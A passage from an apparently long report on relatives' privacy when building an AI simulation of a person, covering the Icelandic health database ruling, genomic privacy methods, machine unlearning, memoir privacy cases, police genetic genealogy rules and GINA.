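A letter this vague doesn't give him enough information to correct specific claims. If he asks for more, Anna could send a short list of the factual claims the simulation is likely to make about him, without the diary entries behind them. He could then dispute a claim that he hit her, for example, while her feelings about him stayed private.

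But if he was violent, or Anna has good reason to fear his reaction, she shouldn't have to contact him at all. She could still reduce the risk of unfairness by asking a relative who knew the family at the time to check the main claims, and by having the simulation say that he has not given his side.

### Telling everyone else

For most of the nearly 300 other people, deleting their material is better than notifying them. The simulation doesn't need messages from the buyer of Anna's bicycle or the former flatmate's cousin, and once those are deleted, there is nothing to notify them about. Writing to 300 people at five minutes each would take Anna 25 hours.

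That leaves friends whose ordinary messages make the likeness more accurate, such as old travel companions. Anna can send each of them a short note or, for messages from a group chat, post it there. The note should say what she is making, what kind of messages she wants to keep, who will be able to use the simulation and how to opt out. She should wait a few weeks before adding the material.

A public post about the simulation would reach more people with less effort, but it wouldn't tell them whether they were in it. It is useful mainly as a backup if Anna later opens the simulation to strangers. Before doing that, she should also contact the people in it again, because a friend who was happy for Anna's mother to hear an old story may not want strangers to hear it.

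### When notice exposes people further

A builder may have to collect more information about people in order to notify them. Anna would have to look for new addresses and could end up with a more complete file on old acquaintances. She should use contact details she already has, and trace someone only if the simulation could seriously harm them and she can't simply remove their material. The Australian rule is a good limit for companies too. A company could use an address to send the notice, but not to advertise its simulations.

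Another risk is that a message might reach a stranger, because several of Anna's contacts have changed their phone numbers. A note such as "I still have your messages about the divorce" would then disclose what Anna was trying to protect.

The choice of recipients can also reveal a secret. If Anna writes only to people who have confided in her, anyone who sees the message on a friend's phone learns that the friend has told her a secret. Suppose she instead sends the same first message to 20 relatives and friends, 3 of whom have told her something sensitive. To someone who sees one of these messages and knows nothing else, there is only a 15 percent chance that its recipient is one of the three. Anna can then discuss the details privately with each of the three.

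## Objection and veto: when one person can stop or limit another's disclosure

In 2003 a young Icelandic woman won the right to keep her dead father's medical records out of a national database because they could reveal facts about her own health. The ruling gave her a kind of veto over someone else's data but did not settle how far such a veto should reach. This matters for Anna because any of 300 people might want a veto.

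### The Icelandic health database

A 1998 law let a private company collect Icelanders' medical records in one database and link them to family trees and genetic data. The license went to deCODE genetics, the company that estimated the DNA of volunteers' relatives. Persónuvernd, Iceland's data protection authority, explains in *Judgment on the Health Sector Database* that the company could obtain records without patients' consent, but that people could tell the Directorate of Health to leave theirs out. The law didn't let relatives opt out on behalf of someone who had died.

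Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir was born in 1985, and her father died in 1991. In 2000 her mother, acting for her, asked the Medical Director of Health to keep her father's records out of the database. The director refused, and the case reached Iceland's Supreme Court.

In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), the Icelandic Supreme Court held that Ragnhildur couldn't use her late father's right to opt out, because a person's rights normally end at death. But she had an interest of her own, because someone could use his records to infer hereditary traits that she might share, and the state offered no expert evidence to the contrary.

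The judges then considered whether the law protected that interest. In theory, nobody could trace the data to individuals. But the law didn't specify which details the company had to encrypt, and the license suggested that it would encrypt only identity numbers and omit names and exact addresses. A patient's age, town, job and disease could still identify them. The law also didn't define what questions users could put to the database or what the answers would contain. Several public bodies were supposed to monitor the queries, but the judges held that monitoring couldn't replace clear rules, and they recognized her right to keep the records out.

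The ruling depended heavily on these facts, and she might have lost if the law had reliably prevented anyone from identifying patients. The ruling had little immediate effect because nobody had started to compile the database.

Gertz (2004), in *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement*, asks how far the court's reasoning would extend. People share as much DNA with a living parent as with a dead one, so children could perhaps sue their living parents to make them opt out. Grandchildren, nieces and nephews might have a claim too. If Icelanders are as genetically similar as deCODE maintained, perhaps any Icelander could object to any other's records.

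DNA that nearly everyone shares reveals nothing new about any particular person. A record's effect on a relative's privacy depends on how much it changes an estimate about that relative, and the change is usually smaller for more distant relatives. The court didn't say how large the change must be to justify a veto, or how to weigh a daughter's objection against the wishes of a living father, who can decide for himself.

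### Releasing as much of a genome as relatives allow

Relatives could instead limit how much a donor's published DNA may reveal about them. In *Reconciling Utility with Privacy in Genomics*, Humbert, Ayday and colleagues describe a program that calculates what the donor can publish without exceeding any relative's limit.

The program measures a relative's loss of privacy at each DNA position by how far the attacker's expected error falls when the donor publishes that position. It then solves this problem:

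maximize Σ uⱼyⱼ, subject to Σ pᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ Lᵢ for every relative i

Here yⱼ is 1 if the donor publishes position j and 0 if the donor withholds it, uⱼ is the position's usefulness to researchers, pᵢⱼ is the loss to relative i, and Lᵢ is the total loss that relative will accept. Relatives can give extra weight to positions they consider sensitive. Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem because it resembles packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit.

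Suppose Anna wants to publish four equally useful positions, and her sister and father will each accept a total loss of 0.5.

| Position | Sister's loss | Father's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If Anna published everything, she would stay within her father's limit but exceed her sister's. Withholding D would reduce her sister's loss to 0.4. Withholding any other single position would leave it above 0.5.

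The program then checks for links between positions. If people tend to inherit B and D together, an attacker could use B to guess D. Suppose this raises the sister's privacy loss by 0.3, to 0.7. Anna must withhold B as well, and can publish only A and C.

A partial veto can fail if the withheld information can be inferred from what is disclosed. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published his genome except for one gene strongly linked to Alzheimer's disease. Other researchers then used the rest of his genome to infer his predisposition to the disease.

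Humbert and colleagues tested the program on 50 positions in the Utah family, with one parent as the donor. In the strictest test, no relative had published anything, and each would accept only a quarter of the privacy loss that full publication would cause. The parent could publish at most 19 positions, or 13 when the program accounted for links between positions. In another test, some relatives had already published part of their DNA, and the limits on privacy loss were twice as high. The parent could publish all 50, largely because the earlier releases had revealed so much. A relative who objects late may therefore have little privacy left to protect.

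The program found most solutions in under a second, but it didn't scale well beyond 50 DNA positions, and people publish up to a million. It also needs every relative's preferences, so Humbert and colleagues suggest default settings or help from genetic counselors. The tested version calculates privacy losses from relatives' actual DNA, so a relative might have to take a DNA test to be protected. Measuring the attacker's uncertainty instead would avoid this.

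Anna could use a similar procedure on her archive. She could have a model guess her sister's illness, remove the passage that helped it most, and repeat until the guess was no more accurate than its guess about a stranger would be. A stronger model might later find other clues, though.

### Privacy budgets that relatives share

Donors can also publish every position but change some values at random, so that nobody can be sure any particular value is true. Yilmaz, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Genomic Data Sharing under Dependent Local Differential Privacy*, use this approach. A number called the privacy budget, written ε, sets how much each published value may reveal. When all three values are plausible, the basic version publishes the true one with probability

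e^ε / (e^ε + 2)

and each of the two wrong ones with probability 1 / (e^ε + 2). With a budget of 0, all three values are equally likely and the published value reveals nothing. With a budget of 1, the donor publishes the true value about 58 percent of the time, and with a budget of 2, about 79 percent.

A child's published value also uses up some of a parent's budget. If the child publishes a 0, the parent loses

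ln((2e^ε + 1) / 3)

This comes to about 0.76 when the child's budget is 1. A parent with a budget of 1 can therefore let the child use up to 1.27.

The losses add up when several children publish. Suppose Anna, her sister and their father each have a budget of 0.5. Either daughter can publish alone without exceeding his budget, but if both publish a 0 at their full budgets, he loses 0.67. So if Anna publishes first, her sister must reduce her budget to 0.259. She would then publish the true value 39 percent of the time instead of 45 percent, compared with 33 percent by pure chance. These figures assume that the father's three possible values were equally likely before either daughter published, which is rarely true of real DNA.

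The scheme favors whoever publishes first, and it stops protecting relatives once they have published their own data. Yilmaz and colleagues assume that these relatives have used most of their budgets, and that counting them would usually prevent the next person from publishing anything. They do not settle how a family would coordinate this.

Randomly changing details would be a bad way to protect people in a simulation. If Anna's simulation sometimes named the wrong illness, her sister could deny having any illness it named, but relatives might believe a false diagnosis. A shared budget, which limits what several simulations can reveal in total, is a more useful idea. If Anna, her mother and a cousin each build a simulation, each simulation might reveal only one clue to the sister's diagnosis, but someone who talked to all three could work it out. Only a limit that covered all three would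 protect the sister, and whoever enforced it would have to keep a file on her.

### A veto over the simulation or over passages

A whole veto lets one person stop the entire simulation. If Anna has 300 contacts, any one of them could stop hers, so she would have nearly the same problem as if she needed everyone's consent. A partial veto covers only material about the person who objects, so she could keep the rest.

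Even a partial veto can cover too much. The Icelandic ruling let Guðmundsdóttir withhold all her father's records, although a note about a broken leg presumably reveals nothing hereditary. Anna's sister could object to the use of her own messages, of everything Anna wrote about her, or of anything that points to her illness. A veto over everything Anna wrote about her would remove most of Anna's childhood from the simulation, since the sisters grew up together. A veto over only the sister's messages and the clues to her illness would protect her nearly as well and remove much less.

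People can also limit a use without removing anything. Members of some DNA databases, for example, can choose whether to opt in to police searches. The sister might let only their mother ask about her treatment. For a group chat, Anna could replace the thread with a short summary that leaves out the person who objected.

The right to erasure in data protection law is also a partial veto, but the law usually exempts private family simulations. In that case, there would be a veto only if Anna chose to offer one.

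### Removing someone from a simulation

Anna's simulation keeps its material in text, so she can act on an objection fairly quickly. She deletes the sister's messages from the archive, along with the passages the software extracted from them for its search index. Then she looks for copies in the facts file, saved conversations and backups. Summaries written by a model are easy to miss because they may describe the sister without quoting or naming her. Finally, she tests the simulation with the questions that used to bring up the material. Any company hosting the simulation must delete its copies too.

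A fine-tuned model is harder to correct because each training example slightly changes a huge number of weights. Machine unlearning tries to undo an example's influence without retraining the model from scratch. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. Other methods combine this with training on material the model should keep.

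*ShadowBench* (2026) tested three of these methods on two small models. One method made Qwen3-8B's answers to direct questions about a target overlap much less with the original text, but the other two changed the answers only slightly. On questions that relied on indirect associations, Qwen3-8B still scored 58 to 69 percent, down from 100 percent before unlearning. The methods removed more information from Llama-3-8B, but they damaged the model so badly that it scored only 37 to 52 percent on a basic sanity check. In Anna's case, a model might stop naming her sister's illness but still explain why the family canceled its holiday.

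Unlearning can also hide a fact without removing it. A language model scores every possible next token before choosing one. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered supposedly forgotten information from these scores, without further training or access to the model's internals. Relatives who see only finished replies couldn't do this, but someone with a copy of the model could.

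Routine compression can bring back facts a model was made to forget. Builders often store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper computer, and the rounding can cancel the small changes that unlearning makes. *QUAIL* (2026) found that this restored 80 percent or more of the forgotten knowledge in the worst cases. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) made forgetting more durable by changing only the layers that matter most for it, in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*.

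Some newer methods hold up better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that compression didn't increase what a model retained from a set of books, but raised its score for retained knowledge from news articles from about 19 to 29. With the method in *Less is More* (2026), an attacker could tell only slightly better than chance whether an example had been in the training data. But a model could pass this test and still infer the sister's illness from other messages.

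Retraining without the material is the most reliable option. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that common unlearning methods left traces of the data even when the models passed standard tests, while a retrained model had almost none. Retraining a large model from scratch can take weeks or months, but Anna would only need to repeat the fine-tuning, because the original model never contained her private messages. If she had kept the archive, she could handle several objections at once. Retraining would be much more expensive for a company that had trained one model on thousands of customers' archives. Builders who expect objections should therefore keep other people's material in text files and fine-tune only on their own less sensitive messages.

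### When a veto would silence someone

If Anna's father hit her, a veto would let him decide whether her simulation could talk about it. Memoir writers have the same problem, and courts have had to decide when someone in a true story can stop its publication.

Susanna Kaysen's 2001 memoir *The Camera My Mother Gave Me* describes how chronic vaginal pain affected her life, including her relationship with a boyfriend who kept pressing her for sex. In one scene he uses force, and she wonders whether he was trying to rape her. She left out his name and changed his occupation and where he was from. Friends, relatives and clients still recognized him as Joseph Bonome, who sued for invasion of privacy.

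In *Bonome v. Kaysen* (2004), Judge Muse of the Massachusetts Superior Court agreed that the details about Bonome in Kaysen's book were intensely private but dismissed his claim. The book explored how illness affects a relationship and when unwanted intimacy becomes coercion, both matters of legitimate public concern, and the details served that purpose. Kaysen was also telling her own story, which she couldn't separate from his part in it. But the judge required private details to be relevant and proportionate to the subject, and it helped that Kaysen had left out Bonome's name.

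According to Publishers Weekly's *memoir lawsuit a victory for publishers* (2004), the ruling also meant that a publisher's decision to release a book could often be enough to show a public interest. This test is very generous, and a family simulation has no publisher whose decision could meet it.

In a British case, the former wife of the pianist James Rhodes objected to his memoir about being sexually abused by his school's boxing coach from the age of six, and about how music helped him recover. She feared that the book would harm their son, who was 11 and had Asperger's syndrome and other conditions. A psychologist supported her, and in October 2014 the Court of Appeal temporarily barred Rhodes from publishing graphic accounts of the abuse.

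Seven months later, the UK Supreme Court unanimously lifted the ban in *James Rhodes v OPO* (2015). The judges held that no general law forbids publishing facts that distress someone, and that the right to tell a story includes the right to choose the words. They also found no evidence that Rhodes intended to harm his son. They noted that a duty of confidence can still limit what a writer reveals.

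That duty decided the case of Loreena McKennitt, a Canadian folk singer whose former friend Niema Ash wrote a book about her. McKennitt complained about 34 episodes, according to Litigation Letter's *Invasion of privacy*. The trial judge considered each one separately. He allowed many that he found harmless, vague or already public, but barred others, including passages about her health, her home and her grief after her fiancé drowned.

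In the Court of Appeal case *Ash & Anor v McKennitt & Ors* (2006), Ash argued that the experiences in her book were hers too. Lord Justice Buxton rejected this because the book was really about McKennitt, who had confided in Ash as a close friend. He thought even the terms of a recording contract were private, although a stranger who found the contract by chance might have been free to discuss it.

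A close relationship helped Kaysen but hurt Ash because Kaysen wrote about her own body and what happened to her, while Ash mostly revealed what her friend had told her or gone through. This distinction is useful for simulations because it gives people control over what they confided without letting them control another person's account of her own life.

### Why a simulation isn't quite like a book

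A judge could read Ash's book and rule on each episode, but nobody can read everything a simulation might say. Anna's sister would have some reassurance if she asked it 100 questions and no answer revealed her illness, but a simulation that revealed it in 3 percent of its answers would still pass that test about 5 percent of the time. The simulation might also answer differently after an update.

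A memoir's author chooses which details to include, and *Bonome v. Kaysen* protected the details partly because they served the book's themes. A simulation's user chooses what to ask, so an aunt who keeps asking about the father's temper could get details that Anna would never have put in a memoir, including things she never wrote. The Icelandic judges had a similar concern about a database with no clear limits on questions or answers, and they didn't accept monitoring as a substitute for those limits. Anna's promise to check the chat logs would be a weak safeguard for the same reason.

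In other respects, a simulation is more tolerable than a published book. It may have a dozen users instead of thousands of readers, though they may be the people whose opinion the father cares about most. Anna can also correct the simulation after relatives start using it, which a publisher can't do with copies it has already sold, so it's less important to settle every objection in advance.

Anna could make the simulation's treatment of her father more like a memoir. She could write a fixed account of him, remove her other notes about him from the index, and have the simulation use only that account when someone asks about him. He could then object to particular sentences, as McKennitt did. The simulation would lose many of Anna's passing thoughts about him and might still add claims she never made, but relatives could compare its answers with what she wrote. When a simulation isn't limited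 to a fixed account, the people it discusses should have a stronger veto, because nobody has chosen the words or checked whether they are fair.

### What Anna's sister and father could stop

Anna already needs her sister's consent to use the diagnosis. A veto would also let her sister change her mind years later, for example if a new partner joined the family chat. The veto should cover her sister's messages about the illness and any clues to it, because the illness is her sister's and she told Anna in confidence. But Anna may have driven her to the hospital and been frightened for months, and that experience is also Anna's, so the simulation could say that Anna had a hard year without explaining why. Her sister shouldn't be able to remove their childhood holidays or shut the simulation down.

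Anna's father shouldn't have a veto over her account of what he did to her. He could reasonably stop the simulation from discussing his health, quoting letters he wrote to her in confidence, or repeating what other relatives told her about his later life. He should also be able to block anything the model made up about him. The Icelandic ruling suggests he could also object on his own behalf to including the sister's diagnosis, because if her illness is inherited, he may carry the variant.

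These rules depend on where the information came from and whose experience it describes, so nobody would have to decide whether he really hit Anna to apply them. However, a false accusation would stay in the simulation, with only his reply beside it, unless he could prove it false or win a libel case. That would be unfair to an innocent father, but a veto would also let a guilty father remove a true accusation.

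Some objections will lead to arguments, and Anna isn't a neutral judge of them. She could ask a relative whom both sides trust to decide. Until the dispute is settled, she should take out anything her sister told her in confidence, since the simulation can run without it for a few weeks and relatives can't forget what they hear. Her account of her own childhood should stay in, or her father could keep it out for months just by objecting.

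## Limits on later use: police searches, discrimination, breaches and company sales

Anna can promise her sister that only the family will talk to the simulation, but her promise doesn't bind police with a warrant, a thief with her password or a company that buys her hosting service. This problem is larger in genetics, because nobody can ask every third cousin for consent or give each one a veto. Lawmakers have responded with rules about what people may do with genetic data once it exists. If enforced, these rules can protect even relatives who don't know about the data.

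### Searching offender databases for relatives

American police usually start by comparing crime scene DNA with CODIS, the FBI's network of DNA profiles from people who have been arrested or convicted. If nobody matches exactly, some states allow a familial search of their own part of the network. Software looks for profiles similar enough to suggest a parent, child or sibling, and ranks them by how likely they are to come from a relative.

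New York has allowed these searches since 2017. Police can run one only after they have failed to find an exact or partial match. The crime must be on a list or pose a significant threat to public safety, and police must have made reasonable efforts to solve it in other ways unless the case is urgent. They must also promise in writing to treat the result only as a lead. The rules don't require anyone to tell the relative or let him object.

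Terrence Stevens and Benjamin Joseph, two Black men with no convictions, challenged the rules because each has a brother in the state's DNA database. In *Matter of Stevens v. New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services* (2023), Chief Judge Wilson held that they could sue, since their brothers' DNA put them at a "unique risk" of police attention. But the case was mainly about whether a state commission had the authority to make the rules, and the men lost because the majority of New York's highest court decided that it did.

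Stevens and Joseph also argued that the commission hadn't properly considered the effect on Black and Hispanic New Yorkers. Wilson replied that the commission had considered the relevant issues and that the searches were rare. Since 2017, police had made 53 requests, including 10 repeat applications. The state had rejected 16 and reported matches in 30, or about five a year. Like the daughter in the Icelandic case, Stevens and Joseph had a recognized interest of their own in a relative's data, but theirs didn't let them veto its use.

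A familial search can implicate only the close relatives of people the police already have on file, so its burden falls on families with the most arrests and convictions. Genetic genealogy, by contrast, uses databases that people join voluntarily, and it can reach a distant cousin of almost anyone. According to Wilson, Maryland and the District of Columbia are the only places in the country that expressly ban familial searches of offender databases, yet Maryland allows genetic genealogy with a judge's approval.

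Disputes over who belongs in a police database therefore also matter to relatives. The Dispute Index's *NYPD Suspect Index DNA database* (2026) tracks a challenge to New York City's separate index of people police have only suspected of crimes. Police took Shakira Leslie's DNA from a cup without a warrant. A federal judge ruled for the city in March 2026, and Leslie has appealed.

### How GEDmatch changed its rules

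In the first accounts of the Golden State Killer case, investigators found him through a third cousin on GEDmatch. The Intercept's *Police Are Getting DNA Data From People Who Think They Opted Out* (2023) cites a later Los Angeles Times account in which the decisive match came from MyHeritage. The genealogist Barbara Rae-Venter uploaded the killer's DNA there without telling the company. She said an FBI lawyer had approved the upload, reasoning that police may "go where the public goes".

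After the arrest in 2018, GEDmatch told its users that police could search for murderers and rapists. Its co-founder Curtis Rogers then made an exception for a violent assault in Utah without telling users. Some objected, and on May 18, 2019, the site excluded everyone from police searches unless they opted in (Genetic Literacy Project, *Consumer genetic testing firms may not be able to block police access*, 2019).

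This gave users a choice, but it soon proved unreliable. Within months, a Florida judge signed a warrant that let a detective search the whole database, including people who hadn't opted in. In December 2019 the founders sold the site to Verogen, which makes forensic DNA technology. Truthout's *Genetic testing company acquired by company with ties to FBI* reported on the new owner's links with law enforcement. In July 2020 hackers briefly made all 1.45 million profiles visible to police, although only about 280,000 users had opted in. In January 2021 the site opted everyone back in for searches that identify human remains.

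Some genealogists had also found that they could manipulate the fields in a comparison tool to make the site show people who had opted out. The Intercept reported that CeCe Moore, a well-known television genealogist, and two others discussed the trick in messages, and that one of them described hiding an identification made this way. Another genealogist admitted at a conference that she had used it up to a dozen times. Moore's representative told Biometric Update that the article contained inaccuracies and misrepresentations (*GEDmatch loophole allows the police to access user DNA without their consent*).

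GEDmatch's owner then confirmed the misuse in a September 2023 statement, without naming anyone. The Legal Genealogist reproduces the statement in *… but no consequences*. A small number of practitioners had bypassed users' choices, trained others to do so and doctored reports to conceal it. The company fixed the loopholes and required practitioners to sign a new contract, but announced no suspensions.

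Even if the opt-out setting worked perfectly, it would hide only a user's own DNA profile. Police could still find her through a cousin who opted in. Natalie Ram, who reviewed the paper on privacy dependencies, told The Intercept that users can consent to a search that identifies themselves, but these searches identify their relatives. Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the same objection to uploading DNA at all.

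A company that hosts simulations could offer a similar setting, with police access off by default. But Anna would control it, so her sister would have to trust Anna's choice, the company's software and every later owner. If the sister agrees to let their mother ask about her treatment, the company should record that as permission for their mother only, and a change to the terms shouldn't widen it.

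### The Justice Department's 2019 policy

In September 2019, the Department of Justice announced an interim policy on genetic genealogy, which took effect that November. It covers federal investigations and other investigations that receive certain federal funds or help. Investigators may use the method for unsolved murders and sex crimes and to identify the remains of suspected murder victims. Prosecutors can also allow it for other violent crimes that pose a serious and continuing threat.

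Before a search, a laboratory must have compared the sample with CODIS without success, and investigators must have followed other reasonable leads. Investigators must also consult a laboratory official and get a prosecutor's agreement. They may use only databases whose operators openly tell users about police searches, and they must identify themselves as police. If the search leads to a suspect, a conventional DNA test must confirm the match before an arrest.

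Genealogists sometimes need DNA from another relative to work out which branch of a family to follow. Investigators should ask that relative for written consent, unless asking could compromise the case. If they collect a sample secretly, for example from a discarded cup, they need a warrant before a laboratory analyzes it for genealogy. They can't use any of the samples to look for disease risks. Once they charge someone, they must ask the database to remove the profile they uploaded.

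The policy gives relatives no right to sue, and it may do little to restrain a determined investigator, as the investigation of the 2022 murders of four students in Idaho suggests. After searches elsewhere failed to solve the case, the FBI turned to the DNA databases GEDmatch and MyHeritage, according to The Star's *To identify suspect in Idaho killings, FBI used restricted consumer DNA data* (2025). Police weren't supposed to use either database this way. Within days, the search led to Bryan Kohberger, a doctoral student nobody had suspected.

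KRDO's *New details emerge in the case against Bryan Kohberger* (2025) reports that Leah Larkin, who writes The DNA Geek, testified that the police version of GEDmatch might not have shown the same matches. The judge still declined to exclude the genealogy evidence, and Kohberger later pleaded guilty. Prosecutors had earlier resisted giving the defense the FBI's family tree, partly because it contained personal information about hundreds of innocent relatives, although investigators had disregarded those relatives' privacy in the search itself.

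### Maryland's law

Maryland turned similar rules into law in 2021. The current version, in Counsel Stack's *§ 17-102*, works in this order:

1. An officer swears that the crime is murder, rape, another serious sexual offense, or an act that poses a substantial and continuing threat to public safety or national security. Attempts count too.
2. The officer also swears that the sample probably came from the perpetrator, that state and national databases produced no match, and that police have followed reasonable leads. Police can skip the last requirement if the threat is continuing.
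3. A prosecutor approves the request, and a judge authorizes the search if it meets the conditions.
4. Investigators search only databases that warn users about police searches and get their express consent.
5. Before taking DNA from a relative, investigators get written consent and record the conversation. They must explain that the relative isn't a suspect and may refuse.
6. When the case ends, a court orders everyone involved to destroy the samples and genealogical data, and relatives who gave DNA receive notice by certified delivery.

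If a relative refuses to give a sample, police can't then collect one secretly. They may collect one without asking first only if they convince the court that asking could lead the suspect to flee, destroy evidence or cause other irreversible harm. Fear that the relative will refuse isn't enough. Investigators must report to the court every 30 days and normally stop after six months.

Under the law, unauthorized disclosure can lead to five years in prison, and deliberately failing to destroy the data can lead to one year. People can sue for at least $5,000 if investigators wrongly collect, keep or disclose their genetic information.

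| Safeguard | Justice Department policy | Maryland law |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a search? | A prosecutor | A prosecutor and a judge |
| What must the database do? | Warn its users | Warn its users and get express consent |
| May police secretly sample a relative who refused? | The policy allows some secret sampling | No |
| Can relatives sue under it? | No | Yes, for at least $5,000 |

After a conviction, the court orders deletion only when the sentence and any later litigation are over, so data from a murderer's cousin could remain on file for decades. The genealogist must hand over or delete everything when the investigation ends, but the prosecutor keeps records that the defense may need.

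The Maryland General Assembly's *Chapter 135 (House Bill 301)* (2025) clarified the conditions for a search. It added a requirement that the perpetrator's identity be unknown and specified that police needn't exhaust every lead. The second change gives investigators more discretion, but judicial oversight and the consent rules remain.

### New York's decision on genetic genealogy

New York's public laboratories can't yet produce the detailed DNA profiles that genealogists need, so police there rely on private laboratories. The State Police have asked to use a technique that can produce these profiles from old, damaged samples. *New York weighs a DNA option* (2026) reports that a scientific panel recommended approval in December 2025, but the state's forensic science commission postponed its decision. The request was on the draft agenda for December 4, 2026.

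Police use of genetic genealogy has substantial benefits. In September 2026, a judge sentenced Jancys Santiago to 25 years for a rape in the Bronx more than two decades earlier. Prosecutors said Santiago was the first person a New York jury had convicted in a sexual assault cold case that used genetic genealogy (Max, 2026, *A Bronx rape went unsolved for 20 years*). Santiago maintains his innocence and plans to appeal.

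*Gilgo case figures say NYS should not delay DNA techniques* (Roy, 2026) describes an October hearing where the sister of a murdered woman urged the commission not to delay the techniques. Defense lawyers worried about distant relatives with no connection to a crime. One asked whether immigration authorities might get the data, or whether officials might use it to identify people seeking abortions. Sarah Chu, of a legal center at Cardozo Law, told the commission that good intentions "are not a safeguard".

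Hindustan Times' *How French Police Skirted European Privacy Laws to Hunt a Serial Rapist* (2026) describes a similar debate in France and elsewhere about letting police search commercial DNA sites.

### If police could question Anna's simulation

Suppose police suspect Anna's sister of a hit-and-run and want to know where she was that night. They can ask Anna, who may refuse to talk or ask for a lawyer. If a company stores Anna's archive, American police generally need a warrant to get the messages from the company, but Anna can hand them over voluntarily. Her sister usually can't challenge the search or the handover, because the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches covers a person's own property and accounts, not a relative's.

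There is no well-known case of police questioning a simulation like Anna's, but police already use records from AI systems. In October 2025, federal prosecutors cited a man's ChatGPT history when they charged him with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles.

A simulation could give police more than the archive does, since it can combine clues from ten years of messages, but it could also invent an answer. A conventional DNA test can confirm or rule out a suspect whom genealogists have identified, but no such test can confirm a simulated memory. An answer that no message supports is only a language model's guess, so police should treat anything the simulation produces about the sister as a lead at most, and rely on the original message if there is one.

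Maryland's other rules would help the sister too. A judge would have to approve questioning the simulation, and could do so only for a serious crime. A rule like the ban on testing samples for disease would keep the police from asking about her illness. If she had refused to talk to the police, they couldn't question the simulation about her instead. This is stricter than the rule for human witnesses, since police can still approach Anna after her sister refuses. One reason to be stricter is that Anna can choose to protect her sister, while a simulation may answer a thousand questions in an afternoon.

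Officers could get around a ban by using someone who already has access. The Intercept reports that because Ancestry doesn't let police search its database, genealogists working with police have given Ancestry test kits to suspects' possible relatives or asked customers to open their accounts. Similarly, an officer could ask a cousin to question Anna's simulation. To prevent this, the law would have to treat the cousin as part of the investigation.

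A company hosting a million simulations would create a larger risk. Police could search all of them for mentions of a man with a particular tattoo, without suspecting any customer. This would be the closest equivalent of genetic genealogy, which Ram calls "a search of all of us". The search could find people who had never used the service but whose friends had. A ban on searching across simulations would protect far more people than a rule about who may question Anna's simulation.

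### Signing DNA files

Erlich and colleagues proposed a technical way for a database to block unapproved searches. Crime laboratories had been formatting their results to look like an ordinary customer's file from a testing company. These files were hard to distinguish from real customer files on a site such as GEDmatch, which accepts files from many companies.

Under the proposal, a testing company adds a digital signature to each file customers download. The company computes the signature from the file with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. When someone uploads the file, the site uses the public key to check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it. Changing even a single DNA value would invalidate the signature.

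If the check fails, the site can reject the file or hold it until someone explains where it came from. It could also let other users find the profile but block its uploader from starting a search. Police could still ask for permission in a particular case, and the site could grant it. Erlich and colleagues published free code for creating and checking the signatures, and expected their approach to take effect faster than legislation.

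The signature mainly prevents outsiders from searching secretly with a disguised file. It proves where a file came from but not why someone uploaded it, so if police persuaded a suspect's cousin to take an ordinary test, the cousin's file would pass. Signatures also wouldn't have stopped the genealogists who exploited a fault inside GEDmatch, and they don't protect against a warrant.

The company hosting Anna's simulation could accept only questions signed by approved users with verified identities. This would keep out a stranger pretending to be her mother, but it wouldn't stop her mother from asking on someone else's behalf. A messaging app could also sign exported chats and attach each sender's preferences, such as "don't use my messages in a simulation". A careful host could then refuse the sister's messages automatically. But Anna could copy the text into an unsigned file, so the host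 would also have to refuse unsigned chats. She could also avoid all these checks by running the simulation on her own laptop.

### Relatives' illnesses as a person's own genetic information

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) protects Americans from some uses of genetic information by employers and health insurers. It covers genetic tests of people and their relatives, as well as diseases their relatives have had. The law counts relatives up to the fourth degree, which includes great-great-grandparents and a first cousin's children.

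The sister's diagnosis therefore counts as genetic information about Anna, their parents, the sister's children and their cousins. An employer with at least 15 workers can't use it to decide whether to hire, promote or dismiss any of them. A health insurer can't use it to set their premiums or refuse them coverage. The relatives don't have to show that they inherited anything or that anyone obtained the information dishonestly.

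The law protects the sister herself less. It covers any genetic test she has taken, but not an illness she already has, because that isn't genetic information about her. For the illness, she would need to rely on disability law at work and on the rule that health insurers can't reject people for existing conditions.

GINA also restricts employers' requests for genetic information, including family medical history. In 2023 the retailer Dollar General agreed to pay $1 million to settle a government lawsuit over medical examinations for warehouse jobs in Alabama. The government alleged that applicants were told to disclose the illnesses of their parents, grandparents and children. In an earlier case in Georgia, a warehouse company took cheek swabs from two workers to find out who had been defecating on the premises. The test cleared both men. A court held that it was a genetic test under GINA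 even though it revealed nothing about their health, and a jury awarded them about $2.2 million.

Under the federal rules, a "request" for genetic information can include an internet search that is likely to reveal it, or eavesdropping on a conversation in order to learn it. So an employer that asked a public version of Anna's simulation which illnesses run in her family would probably be breaking the law. The rules make an exception for information an employer comes across by accident. A manager who asked the simulation about its favorite holidays and heard about the sister's treatment might have done nothing wrong by listening, but still couldn't use that information against Anna's niece.

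This approach suits simulations because it doesn't depend on the sister's consent or her knowing that the simulation exists. The ban applies to the employer, whatever Anna included in the archive. But the ban doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, though some states restrict these too. A life insurer could have a strong financial reason to question the simulation about the family. British insurers have agreed to limit their use of predictive genetic tests, but they can still ask about family history, which is what a simulation is most likely to reveal.

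GINA also protects only families. If one of Anna's friends is drinking again and his employer learns this from the simulation, GINA doesn't apply, because that isn't genetic information. A broader law could forbid employers and insurers from using simulations to investigate anyone on any subject. Such a law would be hard to enforce because applicants seldom learn the real reason they were rejected, so it should require companies to keep a record of any simulation they consult.

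### Lawsuits and deleted conversations

Someone could also want the sister's secrets for a lawsuit. Suppose her former husband is seeking custody of their children and believes her illness would help his case. He could demand the relevant messages from Anna, and a judge would decide whether they were important enough to justify the intrusion. American law generally forbids companies that store private messages from handing over their contents in a civil case, but how this applies to a company that hosts simulations isn't settled.

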